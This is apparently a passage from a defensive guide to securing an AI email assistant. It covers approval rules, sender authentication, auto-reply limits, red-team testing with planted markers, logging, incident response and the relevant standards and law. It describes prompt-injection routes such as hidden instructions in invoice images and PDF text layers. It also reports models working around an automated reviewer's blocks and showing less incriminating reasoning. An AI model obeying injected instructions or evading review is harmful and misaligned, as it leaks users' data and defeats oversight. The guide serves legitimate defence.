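One argument for approving every reply is that nobody can reliably take back a sent email. Most agents let users check only the finished result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). That may be good enough for a spreadsheet, but a finished reply may already have been sent. Approving every reply also means that nobody has to decide in advance which replies are safe, a decision that an attacker could exploit. The reviewer can also catch the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

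The argument for requiring fewer approvals is that reviewers have limited attention. A clerk who has to approve 80 replies a day, 70 of them routine, will have less attention left for the ten that need it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets his coding agent work alone except on work that affects other teams, which he reviews piece by piece. Approval for email replies can likewise depend on who would be harmed by a mistake.

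Some vendors offer an automated reviewer as a third option. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended to make users choose between constant approval requests and a model that reviewed actions with little explanation. Fatigue doesn't affect an automated reviewer, but the version in Anthropic's earlier report missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A broad standing instruction to an email assistant could lead to the same error. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes work themselves.

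For someone who sends a dozen assisted replies a day, approving each one takes little effort and is the better choice. A department that sends hundreds a day should require approval only for replies that could do real harm, provided that ordinary code selects those replies.

### A graded rule

The rule below sorts replies by what they reveal, who receives them and what they commit the company to.

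| Reply | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "We have received your invoice." | Sends it unattended from a fixed template |
| Uses only the thread and records the recipient may read | "The amount agrees with our order." | Sends it unattended if code fills in a template; otherwise asks the clerk |
| Uses other private data | A delivery problem explained from an internal report | Asks the clerk and marks each extra source |
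| Goes to a new recipient | A copy of the order for the supplier's accountant | Asks the clerk to confirm the address separately, then the message |
| Concerns payment details or credentials | Accepting a new bank account, resetting a password | Refuses to send; a person handles it outside the assistant |

If a reply fits more than one row of the table, the software applies the lowest one. If the software can't determine where some of the content came from, it asks the clerk.

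The model shouldn't decide which row applies, because a hostile email could cause it to classify a promise of payment as a simple acknowledgement. The software avoids this by sending unattended replies only from templates that the company has approved. A hostile email can still trigger the wrong template, so every template has to be harmless if sent by mistake. Even the acknowledgement needs the sentence about bank details from the earlier template, or a fraudster could forward it to the payments team as proof that the clerk had accepted the new account.

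When the recipient is new, a separate step for confirming the address makes the clerk look at it before reading a plausible message. The clerk should choose the address from the company's directory where possible. If the address appears only in the supplier's email, the clerk needs to check it some other way.

Approval isn't enough for a change of bank details, because the approval screen can show only what the email and the company's records contain. The clerk can confirm that the reply looks right, but not that the supplier has changed banks. One person should make the telephone check, and a second should approve the change in the payment system. The assistant can remind them to do this, but it shouldn't record the result of the check. Approval isn't enough for passwords and login codes either, and the assistant should never send them to anyone.

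### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove about a sender

Before it replies unattended, the software must verify that the message came from the supplier's domain. Anyone can type any address in the "from" line of an email, so receiving mail servers use three checks.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of servers that may send mail for it. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify with a key published by the signing domain. Each check can pass for a domain other than the one in the "from" line, so DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of them to pass for a domain that matches the one in that line. DMARC also lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

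| Check | What a pass shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The delivering server may send mail for the domain in the hidden return address | That this domain matches the sender the clerk sees |
| DKIM | The signing domain signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since | That the signing domain matches the sender the clerk sees |
| DMARC | SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the visible sender's | Who wrote the message, or whether it is true |

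The assistant should use DMARC to check senders, including when it decides which old messages it may retrieve. The receiving server records the DMARC results in the message's header. A sender can add a similar-looking false line, so the assistant must read only the line its own mail provider wrote.

Legitimate mail sometimes fails SPF or DKIM checks. Forwarding usually breaks SPF because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list of approved servers, and mailing lists often break DKIM by adding a footer. A failed check is therefore a good reason to send the message to the clerk, but it doesn't prove fraud.

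A lookalike domain passes all three checks if the fraudster sets it up correctly, so the software still has to compare the sender's full address with the one on file.

Mail from a hijacked supplier account passes the address comparison too, and an honest employee of the supplier can unknowingly forward a hostile document. DKIM normally covers attachments, but a valid signature shows only that the invoice image hasn't changed since the supplier's server signed it. The image could already have contained a false account number or hidden instruction. Sender checks can keep strangers from getting an automatic reply, but they don't establish that a message's content is trustworthy.

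### Sending while nobody is watching

The mail industry dealt with automatic replies long before language models. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard also called RFC 3834, sets rules for software such as holiday responders. It covers any program that classifies mail sent to one person and chooses a response accordingly, which describes an unattended assistant quite well.

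An automatic reply should carry the header line `Auto-Submitted: auto-replied` so that other software can recognize that no person wrote it. The subject line should also begin with a short label for readers, such as "Auto:". The 2004 standard forbids `auto-replied` on messages that people write themselves, but it doesn't cover drafts that a model writes and a person approves.

If the supplier also uses an assistant, the two assistants can get stuck in a loop. The clerk's assistant acknowledges an invoice, the supplier's assistant acknowledges the acknowledgement, and by morning each mailbox could hold thousands of messages. To prevent this, an automatic responder shouldn't answer mail that has an `Auto-Submitted` header with any value except "no". It must not answer mail with an empty return address, which delivery-failure notices use. It may also ignore mailing lists.

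An automatic reply should normally have one recipient. Software acting for one person should send it only to the return address recorded when the message arrived. Moore advises against the reply-to address because the sender chose it expecting a human to answer. Invoices sent through a billing service often have a return address that differs from the supplier's, so the software should leave them for the clerk to answer.

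**Repeats.** An out-of-office notice should go to the same sender no more than once in several days, and the standard recommends a default of seven. This limit applies to repeats of the same response, but a model can word every reply differently, so an assistant should count all its replies to a sender, whatever their content. A limit of one acknowledgement per invoice number would suit the accounts department.

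Moore recommends brief replies in plain text, without attachments from the original message or much of its wording. The aim in 2004 was to stop people from using responders to pass on spam and viruses, but the same limits also block text that copies itself into replies, as Morris II did. The standard warns against revealing personal information that the sender doesn't already have. It also lets responders limit replies to known correspondents, because even a bare acknowledgement would show a stranger that the address is in use.

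Moore acknowledges that these measures limit damage without preventing every attack. For the clerk's assistant, the software could combine them with the template and sender rules:

```
send unattended only if
    DMARC passed
    and sender == supplier.address_on_file
    and return_address == supplier.address_on_file
    and the message is neither automatic nor from a mailing list
    and template in approved_templates
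    and no acknowledgement has gone out for this invoice
    and replies to this sender in 7 days < 3
    and all unattended replies today < 100
    and the stop switch is off

otherwise: save a draft for the clerk
```

The figures are examples. A company can set them slightly above its normal volume, so that an ordinary busy day doesn't exceed them. The limit on each sender contains a persistent attacker or a loop, while the daily total limits the harm from a fault that affects every supplier at once.

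Delaying unattended replies gives people a chance to stop a mistake. The software can hold each reply for ten minutes, then repeat its checks before sending, which helps if a colleague has since reported the supplier's account as hijacked. During office hours, the clerk can also look through the queue. Experienced users of Claude Code let it work alone for longer but interrupt it more often when something seems wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Without a delay, an email assistant's reply can leave within a second, too fast for anyone to interrupt. Nobody checks the queue overnight, so the company may prefer to hold everything except acknowledgements until morning.

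A stop control should cancel everything in the queue as well as block new messages. It belongs in the program that holds the access token, so that it works even if the model keeps issuing send requests. Google warns that users may be unable to stop a scheduled Gemini task that runs while they are offline, and advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks. An unattended email assistant may also be impossible to stop if the clerk is offline and nobody else can stop it, so at least one other person needs access to the stop control.

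The software should also be able to suspend its own unattended sending. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. An email assistant could similarly switch to draft-only mode when several replies fail their checks within an hour, and stay there until someone reviews the messages that caused the failures.

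## How should the safeguards be tested and monitored?

A company that lets an assistant acknowledge invoices overnight needs to know how often its safeguards fail. Vendors usually report an attack success rate from a test. That number means little unless the company also knows what the attackers were trying to do, how many tries they had, whether they adapted to the defence, and whether they attacked the whole product or only the model.

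### What changes an attack success rate

Attackers can reach some goals more easily than others. NIST, the US standards agency, ran early experiments on hijacking AI agents and recommends looking at results for each kind of task as well as the average. In those experiments, attempts to make the agent run a malicious script succeeded far more often than some others, such as attempts to make it send a harmless email, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers. The clerk's company should therefore ask how often attacks succeed in leaking prices and, separately, how often they succeed in producing false summaries.

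The same model can also perform very differently in different products. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. An email assistant differs from both set-ups. Its recipient checks may stop an attack that fooled the model, and its display software may leak data in a way that no test of the model would reveal, as happened with EchoLeak.

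Testing with attacks that adapt to the safeguards is at least as important. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to a defence could get past most of the published defences it tested. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) distinguishes fixed attacks, automated attacks that change in response to the model's behaviour, and red-teaming, in which people try to break the system.

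Later results mostly agree, with an important exception for safeguards that run outside the model. In tests by *AutoDojo*, the detector PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once software had rewritten them. Some defences that restrict the assistant's actions still gave protection. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups over more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only output filtering in ordinary code did not fail, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, those secrets were planted in advance, and code can recognise a known secret more easily than a competitor's price the model has reworded.

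### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail.

| Success rate per attempt | 15 messages | 100 messages | 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

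A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks will probably let at least one through if an attacker sends 100 messages. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing, though a sender who uses only one address is easy to block.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can err in either direction. It overstates the risk when some tasks resist almost every attack and others are easy to attack, because repeated attempts on the resistant tasks rarely succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, applied to the 4.7% figure, predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

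The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from each failure, because p then rises as the attempts continue. It also does so when the testers measured p with crude attacks and the company faces skilled ones.

A criminal who sends one email to 500 companies that use the same assistant is making close to a single attempt, because the email will probably work at almost all of them or almost none. The formula therefore overstates the chance that at least one company falls victim, and it doesn't estimate how many would fall victim together.

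### What the system cards report

AI developers publish safety test results for each new model in a document called a system card. The most useful recent figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its version of the benchmark as 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

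| Model | Published by | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic, July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | 27.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, late 2026 | 94.3% |

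Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures and also gives 0.2% for a single attempt on Opus 5. Gray Swan's figures come from its public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, but Schneier on Security quotes Anthropic's results without stating whether safeguards were on.

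The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that a model's score can shift by several points from one publisher to another. The gap between 2.0% and 2.3% is therefore too small to be a reason for choosing one model over another, and the exact gap between Opus 5 and Astra doesn't deserve much weight either. Shifts of a few points can't explain the gap between 2% and 94%. Nvidia's Nemotron, at the bottom of the table, is an open model that companies can run themselves, so they would have to supply most of the protection.

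OpenAI tests its models internally with attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it trained to write them. For attacks in outside content, the average success rate dropped from 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% on Astra. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so part of the improvement may be specific to that attacker. For attacks that a user types directly, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05% for Sol. That figure is the wrong one for a vendor to quote about an email assistant, because incoming email, such as a supplier's, is outside content.

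Gray Swan's scores combine several settings, so they give no separate rate for email or for instructions in an attached image. The image tests on Astra's card measure whether the model refuses harmful requests that combine text and pictures, not whether it follows instructions in an attached image. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* lists results from May 2026, ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 50 cases, 2% is one successful attack, and the true rate could be between almost zero and about 11%.

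Astra's card also covers mistakes in simulated workplaces that include email, where tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of these tasks, and in 3.0% when it had a written policy on when to ask the user. The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more, cutting its rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. It didn't measurably reduce Astra's leak rate, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. This is further evidence that telling a model to ask permission can't replace a gate in the software.

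These results quickly become outdated. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra's. The company should find out exactly which model its assistant uses, look up that model's results, and then test the assistant itself.

### A test plan for the clerk's assistant

The test should use the real product, with the same model, connectors, permissions and filters as the clerk's, but in a separate mailbox. Every supplier, price and password in that mailbox is invented, and every outside address belongs to the company. Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools, recommends using code to check what each run changed. For an email assistant, that means checking the sent folder, drafts, saved memory and network records, because the model's own account of what it did isn't reliable enough.

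| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | Plants a harmless request to add a code word, with a different code in each place | A code appears in a summary, draft, tool call or memory |
| False secrets | Puts an invented competitor's price and a false password in other mail | Either leaves in any form, including a web address or file |
| Forbidden calls | Sends requests straight to the program that holds the access token | The program carries out any of them |
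| Normal mail | Runs several hundred ordinary messages through the assistant | The software blocks a legitimate message or the assistant answers it wrongly |

The markers should go in the body of a message, a quoted thread, an invoice image and a PDF. The PDF needs two markers, one on the visible page and one in the hidden text layer. Results should be recorded separately for each place, because a model that ignores instructions in one may follow them in another. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked a harmless marker through 950 runs on five models. One DeepSeek model always carried out the planted instruction when it arrived in the results of a tool call, but never when it arrived through the agent's memory.

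Wang recorded whether the model received each code, saved it, passed it on or acted on it. The clerk's company can use the same stages to find out which safeguard failed. If the code in the PDF's hidden text layer reaches the model, the file conversion is faulty, even if the model ignores the code. If the output filter has to stop the code in a draft, the earlier safeguards failed.

Marker tests don't show how often real attacks would succeed. A model may follow a harmless request but refuse a dangerous one. It may also ignore an odd code word but believe a plausible story about the mailbox, as in the attacks by Wu and colleagues. Before the company allows unattended sending, it should have skilled testers who know the defences write new attacks for this product. These attacks give a better idea of the danger, while the fixed markers are easy enough to run every week.

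**Finding leaks of false secrets takes both code and a human reader.** Code can search all outgoing text, addresses and files for the exact price or password, but it will miss a paraphrase such as "a little over four pounds", so somebody also has to read a sample of the replies. The tester should try to extract the secrets with hostile mail, and also ask innocent questions to see whether the assistant leaks them without an attack.

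The forbidden-call test checks the program without the model. The tester acts as a completely hijacked model and asks the program to email an unknown address, send a message changed after approval, or send anything while the stop switch is on. The program must refuse every time. If it accepts even one request, the code has a fault, however well the model scores on other tests.

Testing the safeguards on normal mail shows how much they disrupt legitimate work. The sample should include legitimate messages that might be held by mistake, such as a real change of bank details, a forwarded complaint and a phishing warning that quotes suspicious wording. If the accounts department receives 300 emails a day, wrongly holding 2% of them leaves the clerk six to sort out, while holding 20% leaves 60. Rerunning the sample with one safeguard turned off at a time shows which ones cause the wrongful holds.

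Testers need to run many attacks before a result of no successes means much. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%. A hundred failed attacks therefore rule out rates above roughly 3%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. The same calculation applies to vendors' tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Even that limit is optimistic, because real attackers don't choose attacks at random.

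The company should repeat the whole set of tests after every change to the model, the system prompt, a connector or the file converter. Vendors can change a hosted model without the customer noticing, which is another reason to run the tests weekly.

### What to log

A hijacked assistant can finish with a perfectly ordinary answer, so the clerk may have nothing to report. The company has to find such cases in the logs. Ordinary software should write them, in a place the model can't change. For a blocked reply to the supplier, an entry might look like this:

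```
Time and task:  09:14:22, task 8812, send on approval
Versions:       model, system prompt and connector in use
Sources:        message 5510 (outside), order 2041 (internal),
                message 4907 (another supplier)
Tool call:      send to supplier's address on file
Checks:         recipient passed; origin FAILED on message 4907
Result:         blocked; nobody had approved it
```

The company can use the list of sources to trace a bad reply to the message that caused it. Once it knows that a message is hostile, it can also find every task that used that message. The log should cover searches, saved memories, created files and requests to outside servers as well as sent mail, since data can leave without a reply.

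Logs can become a second copy of the mailbox if they store the full text of every email. Message numbers and fingerprints are enough for most entries, and the full text is needed only where a check failed. If the company uses a language model to search the logs, any email text in them is still untrusted content.

OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs of misbehaviour, and its internal system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. An email assistant's log should therefore focus on what the model did rather than rely on the reasons it gave. The clerk's company also can't leave monitoring to the developer, because the developer doesn't know who the company's suppliers are or which prices they may see.

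### Warning signs

The monitoring system should alert a person immediately if the assistant makes a tool call unrelated to its task, such as searching for passwords while answering a question about delivery. It should do the same if the assistant tries to create a mailbox rule or save bank details in memory.

A blocked action followed by a similar one also deserves attention. The assistant may simply be trying again, but the log entry looks the same when a hostile email caused the retry. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of runs, mostly by trying nearly the same thing again.

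Other signs show up only across many tasks. If retrieval keeps selecting one outsider's email for unrelated questions, someone may have written it to be retrieved. A sudden rise in replies to one sender could come from a loop between two assistants or from a patient attacker. These patterns can also have innocent explanations, so the system should send the messages to the clerk before it shuts anything down.

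The company can also plant one fake secret in the real mailbox, such as a price quote from a supplier that doesn't exist. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send it anywhere, so if it appears in outgoing mail or a web address, something has almost always gone wrong.

### The order of response

When an alert looks serious, the order matters, because some steps take effect much faster than others.

1. **Stop sending.** The stop switch works in seconds, and anyone on duty should be allowed to use it without first proving that an attack took place.
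2. **Revoke access.** An administrator removes the assistant's permission with the mail provider, which also covers the possibility that somebody has stolen the token.
3. **Quarantine the message.** It has to leave the assistant's search index as well as the inbox, or retrieval may select it again. The administrator should look for copies in other mailboxes and keep one, with the logs, where no assistant can read it.
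4. **Clear the memory.** This includes saved facts, drafts, summaries and files that the assistant produced after it first read the message. If the log doesn't show which of them drew on it, the company should delete them all, after making a copy for the investigation.
5. **Notify the recipients.** The logs show who received a harmful reply and what it contained. Colleagues need to know not to act on it, and suppliers should hear by telephone if it concerned payment, because they have good reason to distrust another email.

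If a payment may already have gone out, someone should call the bank during the first step, because the money can become impossible to recover while an administrator is still searching mailboxes.

The company can rehearse all this with a harmless marker in place of a harmful request and measure how long the assistant takes to stop. After a real incident, the assistant should restart in draft-only mode. The company should add the hostile message to the test set, with a marker replacing its harmful request, and keep unattended sending off until the assistant passes the whole set.

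## What do standards, platform rules and law require?

EU law requires security that matches the risk, and Google and Microsoft set conditions for access to a mailbox. Neither the law nor those conditions expressly require an email assistant to ask the user before it replies or to pass a prompt injection test. Most of the specific advice on safeguards comes from voluntary guidance, which binds a vendor only if a customer writes it into the contract.

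### OWASP's two lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks. In its latest list for language-model applications, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), prompt injection is first, as in the previous edition, and excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third. Excessive agency means that an application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than it needs.

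OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* already recommended all four safeguards that an email assistant needs: separating and labelling untrusted content, filtering input and output, restricting access, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. It also warns that an image accompanying harmless text can contain hidden instructions, but it leaves defences for images largely to future research.

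That edition lists its measures without ranking them. The first is to tell the model in the system prompt to resist interference, but generic warnings of this kind made almost no difference in the trials by Wu and colleagues. The new edition has clearer priorities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP now advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

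The same article reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims didn't notice them. Prompt injection's first place therefore reflects practitioners' judgement rather than how often attacks happen. The evidence for excessive agency is firmer. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly.

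A low rank can mislead a buyer too. Improper output handling, the category closest to the Copilot leaks, was fifth in 2025 and is now last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. But the list covers every kind of language-model application, and improper output handling is a greater risk in an assistant that displays links and images beside private mail than in most of the others.

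OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an assistant that only needs to summarise mail but has a plug-in that can also send it. A hostile email makes the assistant forward private information. OWASP offers three remedies: a plug-in that can only read mail, a read-only permission scope, or a rule that the user reviews every draft and presses "send". Only the third works for an assistant that sends replies.

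In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The list gives EchoLeak as an example of its first entry, "agent goal hijack". Another entry covers people who approve a harmful action because the agent explained it confidently, so the list treats human approval as both a safeguard and something an attacker can exploit.

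Velida's *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* quotes the list's advice on the first entry: developers should treat all natural-language input as untrusted, clean emails and uploaded files before they can influence the agent, give tools the least privilege, and require human approval for high-impact actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a broader principle, "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. For an email assistant, this principle favors draft-only mode unless the company has a good reason to let it send replies.

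### The British and Manx guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its advice on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C, one of its technical directors. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using rights the outsider lacks. Programmers can usually fix this fault in an ordinary program, but he argues that the risk in a language model may never go away completely. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

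He recommends relying mainly on ordinary code that limits what the system can do. Marking untrusted text and training the model can make attacks harder, but he warns against blocklists of suspicious phrases and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also advises logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

The NCSC's post adopts the rule that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the person whose content it is processing. The rule comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the NCSC's example, a model that reads email from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools.

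The rule supports limiting retrieval to the supplier's own correspondence. If applied literally to sending, it would rule out all replies, because no supplier has the right to send mail in the clerk's name. Fixed templates are probably the closest workable design. The post doesn't mention human approval or checks on the text of replies.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, gives stricter advice on approval than OWASP, which leaves developers to decide which actions are high-risk. The Centre classes sending external email as high-risk and says a person should approve it. Under this guidance, a person would have to approve even a one-line acknowledgement to a supplier. The Centre also tells developers not to display a model's output automatically where it could create unsafe links.

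### NIST's work on agents

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences, advises designers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model receives untrusted input. It suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted data only through a narrow interface. Both resemble the designs that separate reading mail from acting on it.

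NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is older than AI agents but fits them quite well. Its least-privilege control covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as the users themselves. Other controls cover how information flows between systems and how a program's output is checked. US federal agencies must select controls from the catalogue, while private companies can choose whether to use it. NIST is also developing "overlays" that adapt the controls to AI systems, including agents.

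In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. It identified hostile data as a source of risk and asked about limits on access and human approval of consequential actions. In February, NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents. A request for comment is not binding, so a vendor that cites this work should name the finished document it follows.

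### Google's conditions for Gmail

Google divides Gmail's permission scopes into three classes and applies the strictest conditions to the "restricted" class, which includes the scopes for reading a whole mailbox and for managing drafts. The scope that only sends mail is in the middle class, "sensitive". Google therefore scrutinises an application that can read the clerk's archive more closely than one that can only write to suppliers in the clerk's name.

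Only approved types of application, such as email clients and productivity tools, may use restricted scopes, and they must request the narrowest scopes that their features need. The developer may use the mail only for features the user can see, and may not use it for advertising or to train general AI models. Its staff may read the mail only in a few circumstances, for example with the user's consent or to investigate a security problem.

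If the application stores restricted data on a server or sends it through one, the developer must also have an independent assessor examine its security at least once a year. The assessment, called CASA, is based on OWASP's general standard for web applications and covers areas such as login, encryption, access control and known software flaws.

**CASA's requirements do not include a test for prompt injection.** An assistant could pass the assessment and still follow a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, published on Android Developers, advises developers to restrict a model's tools and require human approval for all high-impact operations, but this advice is for Android applications and is not a condition of access to Gmail.

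Google does not require verification for applications that a company builds only for its own Workspace users. If the clerk's company writes its own assistant, outsiders might never check it.

### Microsoft's conditions for Outlook mail

Microsoft's publisher verification confirms which organisation published an application. The publisher links the application to a verified account in Microsoft's partner programme, and users then see a blue badge when the application asks for access. The badge helps them avoid impostors that use a well-known vendor's name. Verification doesn't include testing how the application handles hostile mail, so the badge isn't evidence of protection against it.

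With administrator consent, an administrator at the customer's organisation sees the permissions an application requests and grants or refuses them for the organisation's users. Companies can require this for all applications, or let employees themselves approve low-risk permissions for applications from verified publishers. Microsoft changes its recommended settings from time to time, so administrators should check the current policy.

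Neither process tests for prompt injection. When asked for consent, an administrator can still enforce least privilege by refusing permissions the assistant doesn't need. But the administrator approves the connection only once, and that approval doesn't affect whether the clerk approves each reply. Microsoft also runs a voluntary certification programme that examines an application's security in more depth, but applications can access mail without it.

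### GDPR: other people's data in the clerk's mailbox

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations that handle personal data to take technical and organisational security measures "appropriate to the risk". They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people could be. The UK's version of the GDPR contains the same duty.

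The duty falls on the clerk's company, which decides why and how the mail is processed, and normally also on the assistant's vendor, which processes it for the company. The people at risk include many who never agreed to use an AI assistant, such as a supplier's employees, a customer with a complaint, or a colleague who emailed about an illness. A mailbox that receives medical certificates needs more protection than a shared mailbox for invoices.

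Article 32 covers both accidental and unlawful disclosure. A reply that reveals a customer's home address to the wrong person is a failure of confidentiality, whether the cause was a hidden instruction or a model error. The article also calls for regular testing of security measures where appropriate, which supports repeating the mailbox tests after the model changes.

It names none of the four safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a leak doesn't by itself prove that an organisation broke the law. But the organisation has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. After EchoLeak and the NCSC's warning, a company would probably struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

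Article 25 comes closer to a rule of least privilege. By default, an organisation may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule also covers how accessible the data is. An assistant that searches ten years of a department's mail to confirm one invoice is hard to reconcile with this rule.

Breaching either article can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the GDPR may not cover the harms in the clerk's case. A competitor's price list is usually not personal data, and a false summary that leads to a fraudulent payment may not involve a disclosure. The law also exempts people who use an assistant purely for personal or household mail, but not the vendor that processes the mail.

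### Why the AI Act's security article rarely applies

The cybersecurity rule in Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make the model err. That wording could plausibly cover a hidden instruction in an invoice image, although the article doesn't mention "prompt injection". Article 14 also requires human oversight of these systems and mentions automation bias.

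A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if it is intended for a listed sensitive use such as policing, education, credit scoring or recruitment. Answering suppliers is not a listed use, but an assistant could be high-risk if the company used it to filter job applications that arrive by email.

Even then, the rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

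The transparency duties in Article 50 apply to many more systems, because they don't depend on a system being high-risk. They began to apply on 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty probably covers an assistant that answers a supplier unattended, since the supplier's employee could easily believe the clerk wrote the reply. It probably doesn't apply when the clerk reads and approves a draft, because the employee is then corresponding with the clerk.

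A sentence at the top of the reply, such as "An AI assistant sent this message", is a safer way to meet the disclosure duty than the `Auto-Submitted` header from RFC 3834. The header wouldn't satisfy the duty, because people don't normally see it. The duty falls on the provider, usually the vendor, but a company that builds its own assistant may be the provider itself.

Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a form that software can detect, unless the system only helps with standard editing. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have given systems already on sale until 2 February 2027 to comply, so vendors should confirm which date in the final law applies to their product.

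### The four safeguards, source by source

In the table, "not mentioned" means the source doesn't name the safeguard for this purpose. A company may still need the safeguard to meet the general security duty in the GDPR.

| Source | Input isolation | Output filtering | Human approval | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | | | | |
| GDPR, Articles 25 and 32 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required for personal data |
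| EU AI Act, ordinary email assistant | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system (from December 2027) | Not mentioned, but resistance to manipulation required | Not mentioned | Human oversight required, but not approval of each reply | Not mentioned |
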